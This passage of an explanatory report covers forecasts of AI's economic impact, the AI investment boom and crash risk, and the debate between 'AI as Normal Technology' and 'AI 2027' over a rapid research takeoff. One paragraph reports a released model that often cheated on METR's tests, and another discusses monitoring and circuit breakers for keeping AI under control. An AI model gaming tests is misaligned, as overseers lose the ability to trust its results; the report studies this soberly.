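
Some of the disagreement attributed to economics is still disagreement about AI. The calculation combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario, so it counts disagreement over which of the two will happen as disagreement about economics. The scenarios also stop in 2030. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 could give very different forecasts for 2050 because one expects AI to stall in 2031 and the other expects it to improve for 20 more years. The method would attribute all of that difference to economics.

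Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have imagined different systems when they read the same scenario. They think the effect was small, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. The study is good evidence that agreement about AI in 2030 would leave most of the economic disagreement unresolved, but much weaker evidence against Cunningham's view of the decades after that.

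### Why capable AI might leave growth near normal

The average economist gives moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 61%. Even moderate progress includes AI that can do almost any five-day freelance programming job, so a forecast of 2.5% growth is surprisingly low.

Timing explains much of the forecast for the years to 2029. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecast is an average for the five years before, and a system that arrives in 2030 cannot raise output in 2027. The forecast for the late 2040s is more puzzling, since firms would by then have had more than 15 years to use the technology.

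The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, lists the reasons the economists gave. The most common was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Shortages of power plants, chips and data centres could also hold AI back, because new capacity takes years to build however good the software is. Some economists mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars and political instability.

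One argument that AI will add little to growth is that some work still needs people. If AI makes legal drafting almost free but leaves nursing and construction unchanged, spending and labour shift towards those two sectors, which increasingly determine how fast the economy can grow. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Population ageing is a weaker argument because it slows growth with or without AI, so it mainly explains why growth is low to begin with.

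The survey's design may have encouraged cautious answers. Participants saw charts of past growth beside each question, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have kept forecasts too close to history. The survey also asked about only two five-year periods, so an economist who expected a burst of growth in the 2030s followed by a return to normal could not have recorded that forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked at the 20% of all participants, economists or not, who gave the highest growth forecasts for 2030. Some of them expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh an ageing population and political trouble, which is close to the objection in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*.

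### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They choose assumptions about AI and calculate the economic results for three scenarios: modest, substantial and extreme change. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI and has an interest in people expecting a lot from it, though the authors say the views are their own. They used Anthropic's Claude as a research assistant, and data on how people use Claude helped them set the starting point.

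The model separates workers in cognitive occupations, such as managers, programmers and office staff, from everyone else. Cognitive workers make up 62% of employment. The model assumes that AI can affect only cognitive work and that robotics does not advance quickly. Its other assumptions are how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, how much more productive it makes them, and how often it replaces a worker instead of assisting one.

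| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| *Results in 2030* | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
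| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Wages in cognitive work compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other work compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The core of the model is close to Acemoglu's multiplication. Because labour earns 60% of income, the gain in TFP is roughly 0.6 times the share of tasks done with AI times the gain per task, which the model measures in logarithms. For the modest scenario this is 0.6 × 0.04 × 0.30, or about 0.7%, almost the same as Acemoglu's result for a full decade. For the extreme scenario it is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80, or about 14%, close to the 13.4% the model itself gives. GDP rises by more than TFP because higher returns attract more investment in capital. Most of the gap between the two scenarios therefore comes from three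 inputs, and nobody can yet measure their values for 2030.

Korinek and colleagues include research, which Acemoglu was criticised for ignoring, and find that by 2030 it adds well under 1% to labour productivity in all three scenarios, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas accumulate slowly. They warn that this is probably a lower bound, since the model omits some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

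The model represents bottlenecks by assuming that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. With no extra capital, output would then only roughly double if AI did 30% of all tasks at no cost. But doubling output within ten years would still mean growth of about 7% a year, so bottlenecks of this strength cannot explain near-normal growth unless AI also spreads slowly or saves little on each task.

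In the extreme scenario, nearly the whole gain goes to the owners of capital. Total labour income is about the same as it would have been without AI, because the economy is a third larger but workers' share of income is a quarter smaller. Cognitive workers, such as office staff, lose income, while workers such as electricians gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' income would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. The size of the gain also depends on how quickly investors can supply more capital. Across the values they test, GDP ends up between 21% and 43% higher.

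Anthropic's growth figure of 15.4% and the 3.3% that economists expect under rapid progress cover different periods. Anthropic's is for a single year, after growth has risen steeply. Averaged over the six years from 2024, growth is about 2.3% a year in the modest scenario, 3.4% in the substantial one and 6.9% in the extreme one. The median economist's forecast for rapid AI progress is therefore close to Anthropic's substantial scenario, and economists' overall forecast lies between the modest and substantial scenarios.

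Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. Among the 3,259 who answered every question used in the model, the median answers imply GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, and growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, the median was 2.4% a year to 2029. The different periods and samples explain part of the gap. But people may also expect capable AI without working out its effect on GDP, or may not believe that doing tasks faster makes a whole economy richer.

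### Evidence from firms and workers

Evidence on actual use is closer to the modest scenario so far. Korinek and colleagues cite US Census Bureau figures showing that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025. Those firms tended to be large and employed 32% of workers. In 23% of firms, workers used generative AI for their own tasks. A firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for one small job, so the researchers assume that in mid-2026 people used AI for only about 10% of the work it could affect. By their cautious measure, AI could affect 14% of all tasks, so people did about 1.4% of the economy's tasks with it.

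From there, the modest scenario requires use to almost triple by 2030. The extreme one requires it to grow about 21-fold, doubling every nine or ten months.

Gains on individual tasks are easier to find. Korinek and colleagues use a gain of 35% to 57% per task, drawn from field trials and studies of leading firms, including work by Demirer and others published in 2026. Researchers who estimated time savings from people's conversations with Claude found a much larger gain, a fivefold speed-up. That estimate is probably too high, because conversations don't include the time people later spend checking the answer and fitting it into the rest of the job. Even a gain of 57% on 1.4% of tasks would raise TFP by less than 0.4%, which is hard to detect in national statistics.

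The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Employment of older workers in the same occupations changed little, as one would expect if firms use AI for the simple work they once gave to beginners.

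Danish data cast doubt on that explanation. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers, but it was no larger in firms that had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing beginners, the firms using it should have cut more of those jobs. Something else, such as weaker demand in the same industries, may have caused at least part of the decline. Karger and colleagues also cite research showing that employment in American sectors exposed to AI has lagged since late 2022, while wages there have not fallen. Another study they cite found the overall mix of occupations broadly stable.

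These results fit AI staying a modest technology, but Korinek and colleagues point out that they also fit the early stage of a much larger effect. Their three scenarios differ by only a few tenths of a percent of GDP up to mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.

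## The investment boom and what a crash would show

AI has barely shown up in national output so far, but companies are investing as if it soon will. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the companies' guidance and finds that they spent 84% more between July and September than a year earlier. Bank of America estimates that the large data-centre operators could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

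Investors in AI are betting on profits, which depend partly on what AI can do but also on competition, interest rates and timing. A crash could therefore have causes that have little to do with the technology.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) give the main figures. OpenAI is still private, and most of what outsiders know about its revenue comes from The Wall Street Journal. The Journal's latest report appears in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* adds the Journal's figure for the third quarter.

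| Company | Measure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts in a prospectus, which an auditor must check |
| Anthropic | Revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Company's interim accounts, which need no audit |
| Anthropic | Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | The same |
| OpenAI | Revenue, July to September 2026 | About $10 billion | Press report |
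| OpenAI | Annualised revenue, end of September | Close to $50 billion | Company's finance chief, in an interview |
| OpenAI | Annualised revenue, end of November | $50 billion | Unnamed sources; Reuters could not verify it |

OpenAI's annualised figure combines revenue from current subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, so the company has not yet received most of that money. If the November figure is right, OpenAI's sales stopped growing for two months and ended nearly 20% below its target.

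Most of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss over nine months is an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into shares rose in value. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on computing capacity it had rented at short notice and at high prices. OpenAI has less revenue and loses far more money.

### What the spending would have to earn back

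A rough calculation shows how much revenue the four technology firms need. Suppose they spend $730 billion in 2026, all of it on AI, and the equipment lasts n years. Suppose also that half of each dollar of revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs. To recover the money without any profit, they need:

revenue per year = $730 billion / (0.5 × n)

If investors also want a return of r a year, the amount rises to:

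revenue per year = $730 billion × r / (0.5 × (1 − (1 + r)^−n))

| Assumed life of the equipment | Revenue a year to recover the cost | Revenue a year for a 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $487 billion | $587 billion |
| 5 years | $292 billion | $385 billion |
| 8 years | $183 billion | $274 billion |

The assumptions are debatable. For example, Amazon's budget also pays for warehouses, and buildings last longer than chips. But the sums are large whichever assumptions are used. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion, and they pay much of it to the firms that rent them computers.

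They are not the only customers. Amazon's cloud division took in $46 billion in the same quarter, 39% more than a year earlier, and Microsoft's Azure took in $33.2 billion, 48% more. Their combined annualized revenue was about $95 billion higher than a year earlier, though not all of the increase came from AI. A few more years of similar growth would pay for the equipment bought in 2026.

But the companies plan to keep investing after 2026. On the five-year assumption, the spending Bank of America estimates for 2027 would require another $465 billion of revenue a year. Even if spending stayed at $730 billion a year, AI revenue would eventually have to reach $1.46 trillion a year just to replace equipment as it wears out. AI that earned that much would hardly be a modest technology, so if AI does remain modest, many of today's investors will almost certainly lose money.

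### Whether this is a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay far more for assets than future profits will justify. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) worry about how AI companies fund one another. A chip maker or cloud company invests in an AI company, which promises to buy the investor's chips or rent its servers. If the AI company fails, the investor loses its stake and a customer. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, count 14 such deals since 2023, with about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt exchanged for $1.4 trillion in promised revenue.

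Borrowing has grown quickly too. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, took comfort that shareholders had funded most of the boom, according to Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish article on the fund's new warning. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that large data-centre operators now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024. Amazon, Google's owner Alphabet and Meta had $36 billion left over after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 but were $45 billion short a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

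The case against a bubble starts with demand. Anthropic earned almost four times as much in one quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025, and its operations roughly break even. Nicholas Mersch, an analyst at Purpose Investments, argued in March that customers are using the capacity companies build, whereas much of what was built in the dot-com years went unused. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026), which quotes him, concludes that the open question is whether companies can afford to borrow and build enough. The biggest spenders are also very profitable. Seven large technology firms made $142 billion in net profit in the third quarter, 21% more than a year earlier.

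Both sides can be right, because a product can be in strong demand while its makers build too much capacity or charge too little to recover their costs. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Alphabet's problem is that Google's AI answers bring in less advertising than the search links they replace. Its shares lost nearly $500 billion in value on 29 October, a record for the company, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

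That loss was part of a wider fall. Technology shares peaked on 6 October, and the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, mostly in technology, fell more in the week to 20 November than in any week since March 2020. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that on 25 November the Nasdaq-100 briefly stood 20% below its record and an index of chip makers was down 43% from its June peak. The Nasdaq-100 ended the month about 17% down. Technology shares fell sharply again on 4 December after the news about OpenAI's revenue.

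Disappointment with AI explains only part of the sell-off. American inflation had reached 3.8%, investors expected higher interest rates, and President Trump had announced new tariffs. In The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG blamed higher interest rates and doubts about financing. Some traders also expected the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections to bring stricter regulation.

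### Two earlier crashes

The Nasdaq Composite, a broader index, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Many internet companies failed, and Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value. But internet use kept growing, from about half of American adults in 2000 to about three-quarters in 2010. Investors had been right that the internet would change commerce, but many had paid too much or backed the wrong companies.

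Expert systems, popular in the 1980s, turned out differently. These programs stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Digital Equipment Corporation used one, XCON, to check that the parts in a customer's computer order would work together. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran much of this software collapsed, and many expert-system companies closed or shrank over the following years. The approach itself was limited, because engineers had to write and update thousands of rules by hand and the programs failed on cases the rules did not cover. Rule-based software survived in narrow uses, but researchers got much further with programs that learn from data.

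Even then, the crash was poor evidence of those limits. The specialised computers lost their market largely because cheaper general-purpose machines could run the same programs. People learned what was wrong with expert systems by trying to maintain and extend them.

### What a crash would be evidence of

Share prices can fall a long way without any change in what investors expect AI to do. A profit that a company will make in n years is worth this much today:

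value today = profit / (1 + r)^n

Here r is the yearly return that investors demand. At 8%, $100 of profit in ten years is worth $46 today. If investors demand 9% instead and expect the profit two years later, its value falls 23%, to $36. That is more than the Nasdaq-100 had lost at its lowest point in November.

Anthropic's shares are an extreme case. They listed at $83, fell to $73.85 on 25 November, and by 3 December stood 45% above the listing price. They rose about 63% in those eight days, but nobody learned anything of comparable significance about the abilities of Anthropic's models.

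Good technical news can also lower share prices. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a cheaper model in July, and AI shares fell. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) describes another fall in September, after the heads of AI companies called for slower development. The IMF sees growing evidence that AI will either need less investment or produce smaller economic gains than expected. Either would hurt the companies that build data centres, but only smaller gains would suggest that AI will stay a modest technology.

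A crash should still change people's minds a little. Suppose someone gives a modest outcome a 30% chance, close to what LEAP's experts gave AI mattering less than electricity or the car by 2040. Suppose they also think a crash is 90% likely if the outcome is modest and 50% likely if it isn't, because railways and the internet had crashes too. After a crash, they should raise the 30% to:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 44%

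If the chance of a crash in the more dramatic futures were 20%, the result would be 66%. How much we can learn from a crash therefore depends on how often investors overinvest in technologies that succeed, and they seem to have done so often in the past.

The reasons customers give for leaving would be more informative than share prices. If firms cancelled subscriptions because agents could not do the work, that would be direct evidence about the agents' ability. OpenAI's two flat months are closer to such evidence than anything in the stock market, since the unnamed sources blame a lukewarm reception for its GPT-6.2 models. But customers may have moved to Anthropic, or used the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and paid less for the same work, so revenue across all AI companies is a better guide than revenue at one.

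### How a crash could slow progress

Investment also affects AI progress, because AI companies need outside money to keep improving their models. OpenAI has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, the yearly cost would be nearly four times its current annualised revenue. Anthropic has commitments of $895 billion, most of them for computing and infrastructure. If investors refuse to cover the gap between these commitments and revenue, the companies will have to renegotiate or build less.

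A crash would hurt training because a new model earns nothing until it is on sale. Training compute now grows fivefold in a year. If a crash froze budgets and better chips gave 40% more compute per dollar each year, the same growth would take almost five years. Researchers could still find better methods, though they need compute to test those too.

The IMF warns that a reassessment of AI's prospects could sharply reduce investment, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). The Bank of England has found that some private lenders are becoming choosier about data-centre projects, as Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports. By late November the yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, had risen to almost 18%. A company that buys equipment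 with a five-year loan pays about 28% more each year at 18% interest than at 8%. OpenAI has cut the size of its latest funding round.

The largest firms had not cut back by the end of October. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. They set those plans before the worst market falls, so their 2027 budgets will be a better test. Anthropic and OpenAI each have well over $100 billion to draw on, enough to get them through a short slump. A crash could help the survivors for a while, since bankrupt companies would sell their data centres cheaply. That benefit would fade sooner than it did with the fibre-optic cables of the dot-com years, because AI chips go out of date much faster.

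A long shortage of money could therefore help keep AI modest even if the technology itself could have gone further. Someone looking back from 2035 might conclude that AI had reached its natural limits, when companies had only stopped paying for larger models. They could check by looking at the developers who kept spending. If those developers' models kept improving as before, money was the constraint, and rapid progress could resume once lenders returned. If their models also stalled, researchers would probably need a different approach.

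## AI as a normal technology against a rapid takeoff

By late 2026 AI systems could solve mathematical problems that had defeated specialists, but their effect on national output was still hard to detect. Two detailed accounts of AI's future, both published in April 2025, differ on how quickly this gap will close. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will take decades to change the economy, as powerful technologies normally do. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors think the gap will close abruptly once AI can do AI research.

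### From a new method to a changed economy

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They think AI could automate most mental work in the long run, much as machines took over most physical work. That would be a far larger change than the "very effective chatbots" outcome. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that might escape human control.

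"AI as Normal Technology" divides progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products. People and firms adopt the products. Finally, organisations, laws and habits change as use spreads through the economy. The paper argues that AI brings benefits and harms mainly in the later stages, and that something slows progress at every stage.

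AI products take time to develop because they often have to learn from mistakes in real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of play against itself to surpass people at chess. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous, so developers could expand testing only a little at a time. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, and an AI system might have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm.

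Adoption is even slower where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool from the company Epic shows why caution makes sense. It was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and seemed accurate in the company's tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

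For the last stage, their main example is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, productivity statistics still showed little benefit from electricity. Factory owners made large gains only when they also redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more freedom, and changed how they hired and trained people. The comparison is good evidence that organisations can take a long time to adapt to a useful technology, but weaker evidence about how long they will take to adapt to AI, since software needs fewer new buildings.

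Research also has limits. AI researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas, and neglected neural networks for decades. A study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on slow research, because the other stages would still take time.

### Intelligence, power and resilience

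People who fear superintelligence often place animals, humans and future AI on a single scale of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more. Modern people are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think AI alone should be compared with people who use AI.

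In chess, a human partner adds almost nothing to a strong program, because the game rewards fast calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like that. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and other political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. When a task requires superhuman speed, as controlling a nuclear reactor does, engineers already build narrow automatic systems and leave people in charge of the overall system.

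Companies can keep control of an AI system without having a person approve every action. They can audit it before release, monitor it in use, give it access only to what it needs, and build in circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. They also expect firms to stop using an unreliable system, such as a robot that steals paperclips when told to get them quickly, before giving it important work.

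That last argument now looks too optimistic. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public even though it often cheated on METR's tests. No catastrophe followed, and a coding assistant has far less power than a system that runs an electrical grid. But customers can evidently adopt a product that exploits loopholes if it is useful enough in other ways.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. They favour early-warning systems, accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, all of which should be useful however AI develops. They also support competition and the open release of models, but more cautiously, because they accept that these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

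Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who may hold powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and governments would need ever more intrusive enforcement as costs fell. If only a few models remained, a flaw in one could affect thousands of products, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restrictions on a model also do little against some kinds of misuse. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so they would put more effort into email filters and secure browsers.

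The argument depends on how good the other defences are, and Narayanan admits that defences against pandemics are terrible.

### The loop in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

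In the story, OpenBrain's researchers improve their algorithms 50% faster in early 2026 than they could without AI. Later versions of the same model double the pace, and in January 2027 a new model triples it. The new model designs and runs experiments almost as well as the best human experts, but is only as good as a below-average company scientist at deciding which experiments are worth running. By March, AI codes better than any engineer, and by August it does research better than any scientist. In December it surpasses people at every mental task. The story has two endings, one in which the companies race on and a more hopeful one in which they slow down.

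A speed-up of 1.5 means that a week of work with AI produces as much progress in algorithms as a week and a half without it, including the time spent waiting for experiments. It doesn't cover progress from more compute, which the authors think accounts for about half of total progress.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the reasoning behind the dates. They begin with a "superhuman coder", AI that does the coding for AI research as well as the best engineer, but 30 times faster and in very large numbers. They guess that coding would then go about 100 times faster but research as a whole only five times faster, since people would still have to choose experiments, wait for results and discuss them. Even a fivefold speedup is a bold estimate, because if nothing else about research changed, coding would have to take up about 80% of the work today. But they expect some of the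 gain to come from companies reorganising their projects once coding is fast and plentiful.

For each later step, they estimate how many years human researchers would need without AI's help or extra compute, and how much AI would speed them up. The table divides those years by the speed-up at the start of each step. The last two columns use smaller speed-ups for comparison.

| Step | Human research needed (median) | Forecast speed-ups: 5, 25, 250 | Speed-ups of 5, 15, 45 | Speed-up stays at 5 |
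|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| To a vastly better researcher | 19 years | 9 months | 15 months | 3.8 years |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 5 months | 2.1 years | 19 years |
| Total | 118 years | 2 years | 4.2 years | 24 years |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate for the whole process is about one year, because they assume the speed-up keeps growing during each step. Each step is about five times as hard as the one before, so progress accelerates only if the speed-up grows at least as quickly. Even a four-year takeoff would be very fast. The forecast holds under fairly pessimistic assumptions about the speed-ups, as long as they keep growing.

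It is much more fragile in other ways. The estimates of human research time rely heavily on intuition, as the authors acknowledge, and the 80% range for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Even assuming a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their 80% range for superintelligence extends beyond 2100. Some research may also need real-world trials that faster thinking cannot shorten, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the loop to slow.

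*AI 2027* sets its story in 2027 because its authors thought that was the single most likely year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggests treating the story as faster than about 80% of possible futures.

### What the two sides said to each other

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander and his colleagues argue against Narayanan and Kapoor that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption, however slowly cautious institutions move. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for detecting sepsis, but doctors had started using ChatGPT, mostly without waiting for their institutions. One study found that 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions.

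A doctor who asks one question a month counts towards that 76%, so the figure is weak evidence about the size of the effect. It does show that general-purpose AI can enter a regulated profession through its individual members, which the older software in Narayanan and Kapoor's sample could not do. The reply's more important point is that a rapid takeoff in AI research needs only the AI companies to adopt AI quickly. They face little regulation, know how to use their own models, and have strong reasons to use them.

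On the speed limit, the reply points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars took decades because their software learned inefficiently, and better AI might not have that problem. This is a good answer to the claim that AI must always need huge amounts of real-world data, but it doesn't fully answer the point about unwritten knowledge, since even a brilliant new employee who learns fast has to spend time inside a firm to find out how it works.

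The two sides also disagree about how far AI could surpass people. Alexander and his colleagues accept that intelligence, like size, is hard to compare in close cases, but say that large differences are still clear, as between a jumbo jet and a person. They see no reason to think today's best human forecasters are near the limit of forecasting ability, because better methods have repeatedly beaten the previous best. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this record supports their own view, because people improved by using better data and tools, and AI will give them more of both.

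Narayanan and Kapoor also think the reply concentrates on the wrong disagreement. Alexander thinks everything depends on whether AI can improve itself in a loop. They doubt that such a loop is close, but say that even if it happened, better technical design could not remove obstacles outside the system, such as missing data, laws and slow organisations. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves one.

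In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan looked for observations that would distinguish the two views. Cotra suggested that AI might learn mostly from games, code and simulations, then apply those skills to real work after very little practice. Narayanan agreed that this would count against a speed limit on AI progress. He would also be convinced by an agent that could reliably do something like plan a wedding, even at a price nobody would pay, because prices fall quickly. A general assistant that could send emails and book flights without special preparation by 2026 would have been "a big shift".

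Cotra worried that companies might use their best AI almost entirely for their own research, so outsiders would see little until very late. She also said that automating every job would take as long as the most cautious profession takes to adopt AI, but that a single reckless user could cause a catastrophe before then. When she asked about a trial in which AI helped school students make smallpox, Narayanan said he could accept some form of pause if it would really keep the ability from attackers.

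In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Nicholas Carlini organised. Some of them had spent two days that summer looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. They all think AI will behave like a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", which they define as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best people. They also agree that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to develop gradually through contact with the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

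Both groups also want independent audits, more open AI companies and governments that can follow what the companies are doing. They think current AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that it would be dangerous for a company to improve its AI rapidly in secret. They differ most on whether governments should slow research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Kokotajlo, Larsen and four others proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Their plan would also spread power among more companies and countries, an aim that Narayanan and Kapoor share.

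### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later, then partly back. When they published the scenario, their median dates for strong AGI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Lifland's 2035 and Larsen's 2033. A month later, a new version of their model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old version had. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

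Events in early 2026 reversed some of that change. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. They count coding as automated once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A later update from the project shortened the forecasts slightly more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) raised its author's estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The forecast changed after he saw AI complete very large programming projects, though mainly ones that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check.

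The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic allows a rough comparison with the scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that algorithms and compute each contribute about half of AI progress. If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, by a factor of m, then:

overall speed-up = (1 + m) / 2

An overall speed-up of 1.9 would make m about 2.8. METR's 95% interval for the overall speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, would put m between 2 and 4.6. The scenario has m at 3 in January 2027, so on this reading the real acceleration is close to the scenario's schedule.

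But this reading probably overstates AI's contribution by attributing the whole acceleration to it. Extra computing capacity and catching up with rivals probably explain part of the acceleration, and OpenAI attributes only a smaller share of its own faster progress to automation.

Current agents are well behind those in the story. In October, OpenAI's agents still needed help with most research tasks of four to eight hours, so they were far from doing research engineering almost as well as the best experts. Models also designed useless tests for METR, which suggests that they still struggle to choose worthwhile experiments. Such agents can save researchers time if their failures are easy to spot, but they are not yet close to running the loop alone.

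Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to contribute gradually more to AI research, and the measurements so far are consistent with that. If AI ends up making this research around two or three times as fast, the labs will have a very useful tool, but the speed-up will not lead to a rapid takeoff. If the speed-up passes five times when coding is fully automated and then keeps rising, Kokotajlo and Lifland will be right about the most important part of their forecast. Even then, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that hospitals, courts and factories will change slowly.

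Narayanan told Cotra that he would change his views substantially if internal company records showed AI leading teams and moving large sums of money. METR came closer to seeing such records at Anthropic, but outsiders can't judge what they show because of the company's redactions.

### Predictions that can now be checked

*AI 2027* contains specific figures for 2025 and 2026. The table compares some of them with results described earlier.

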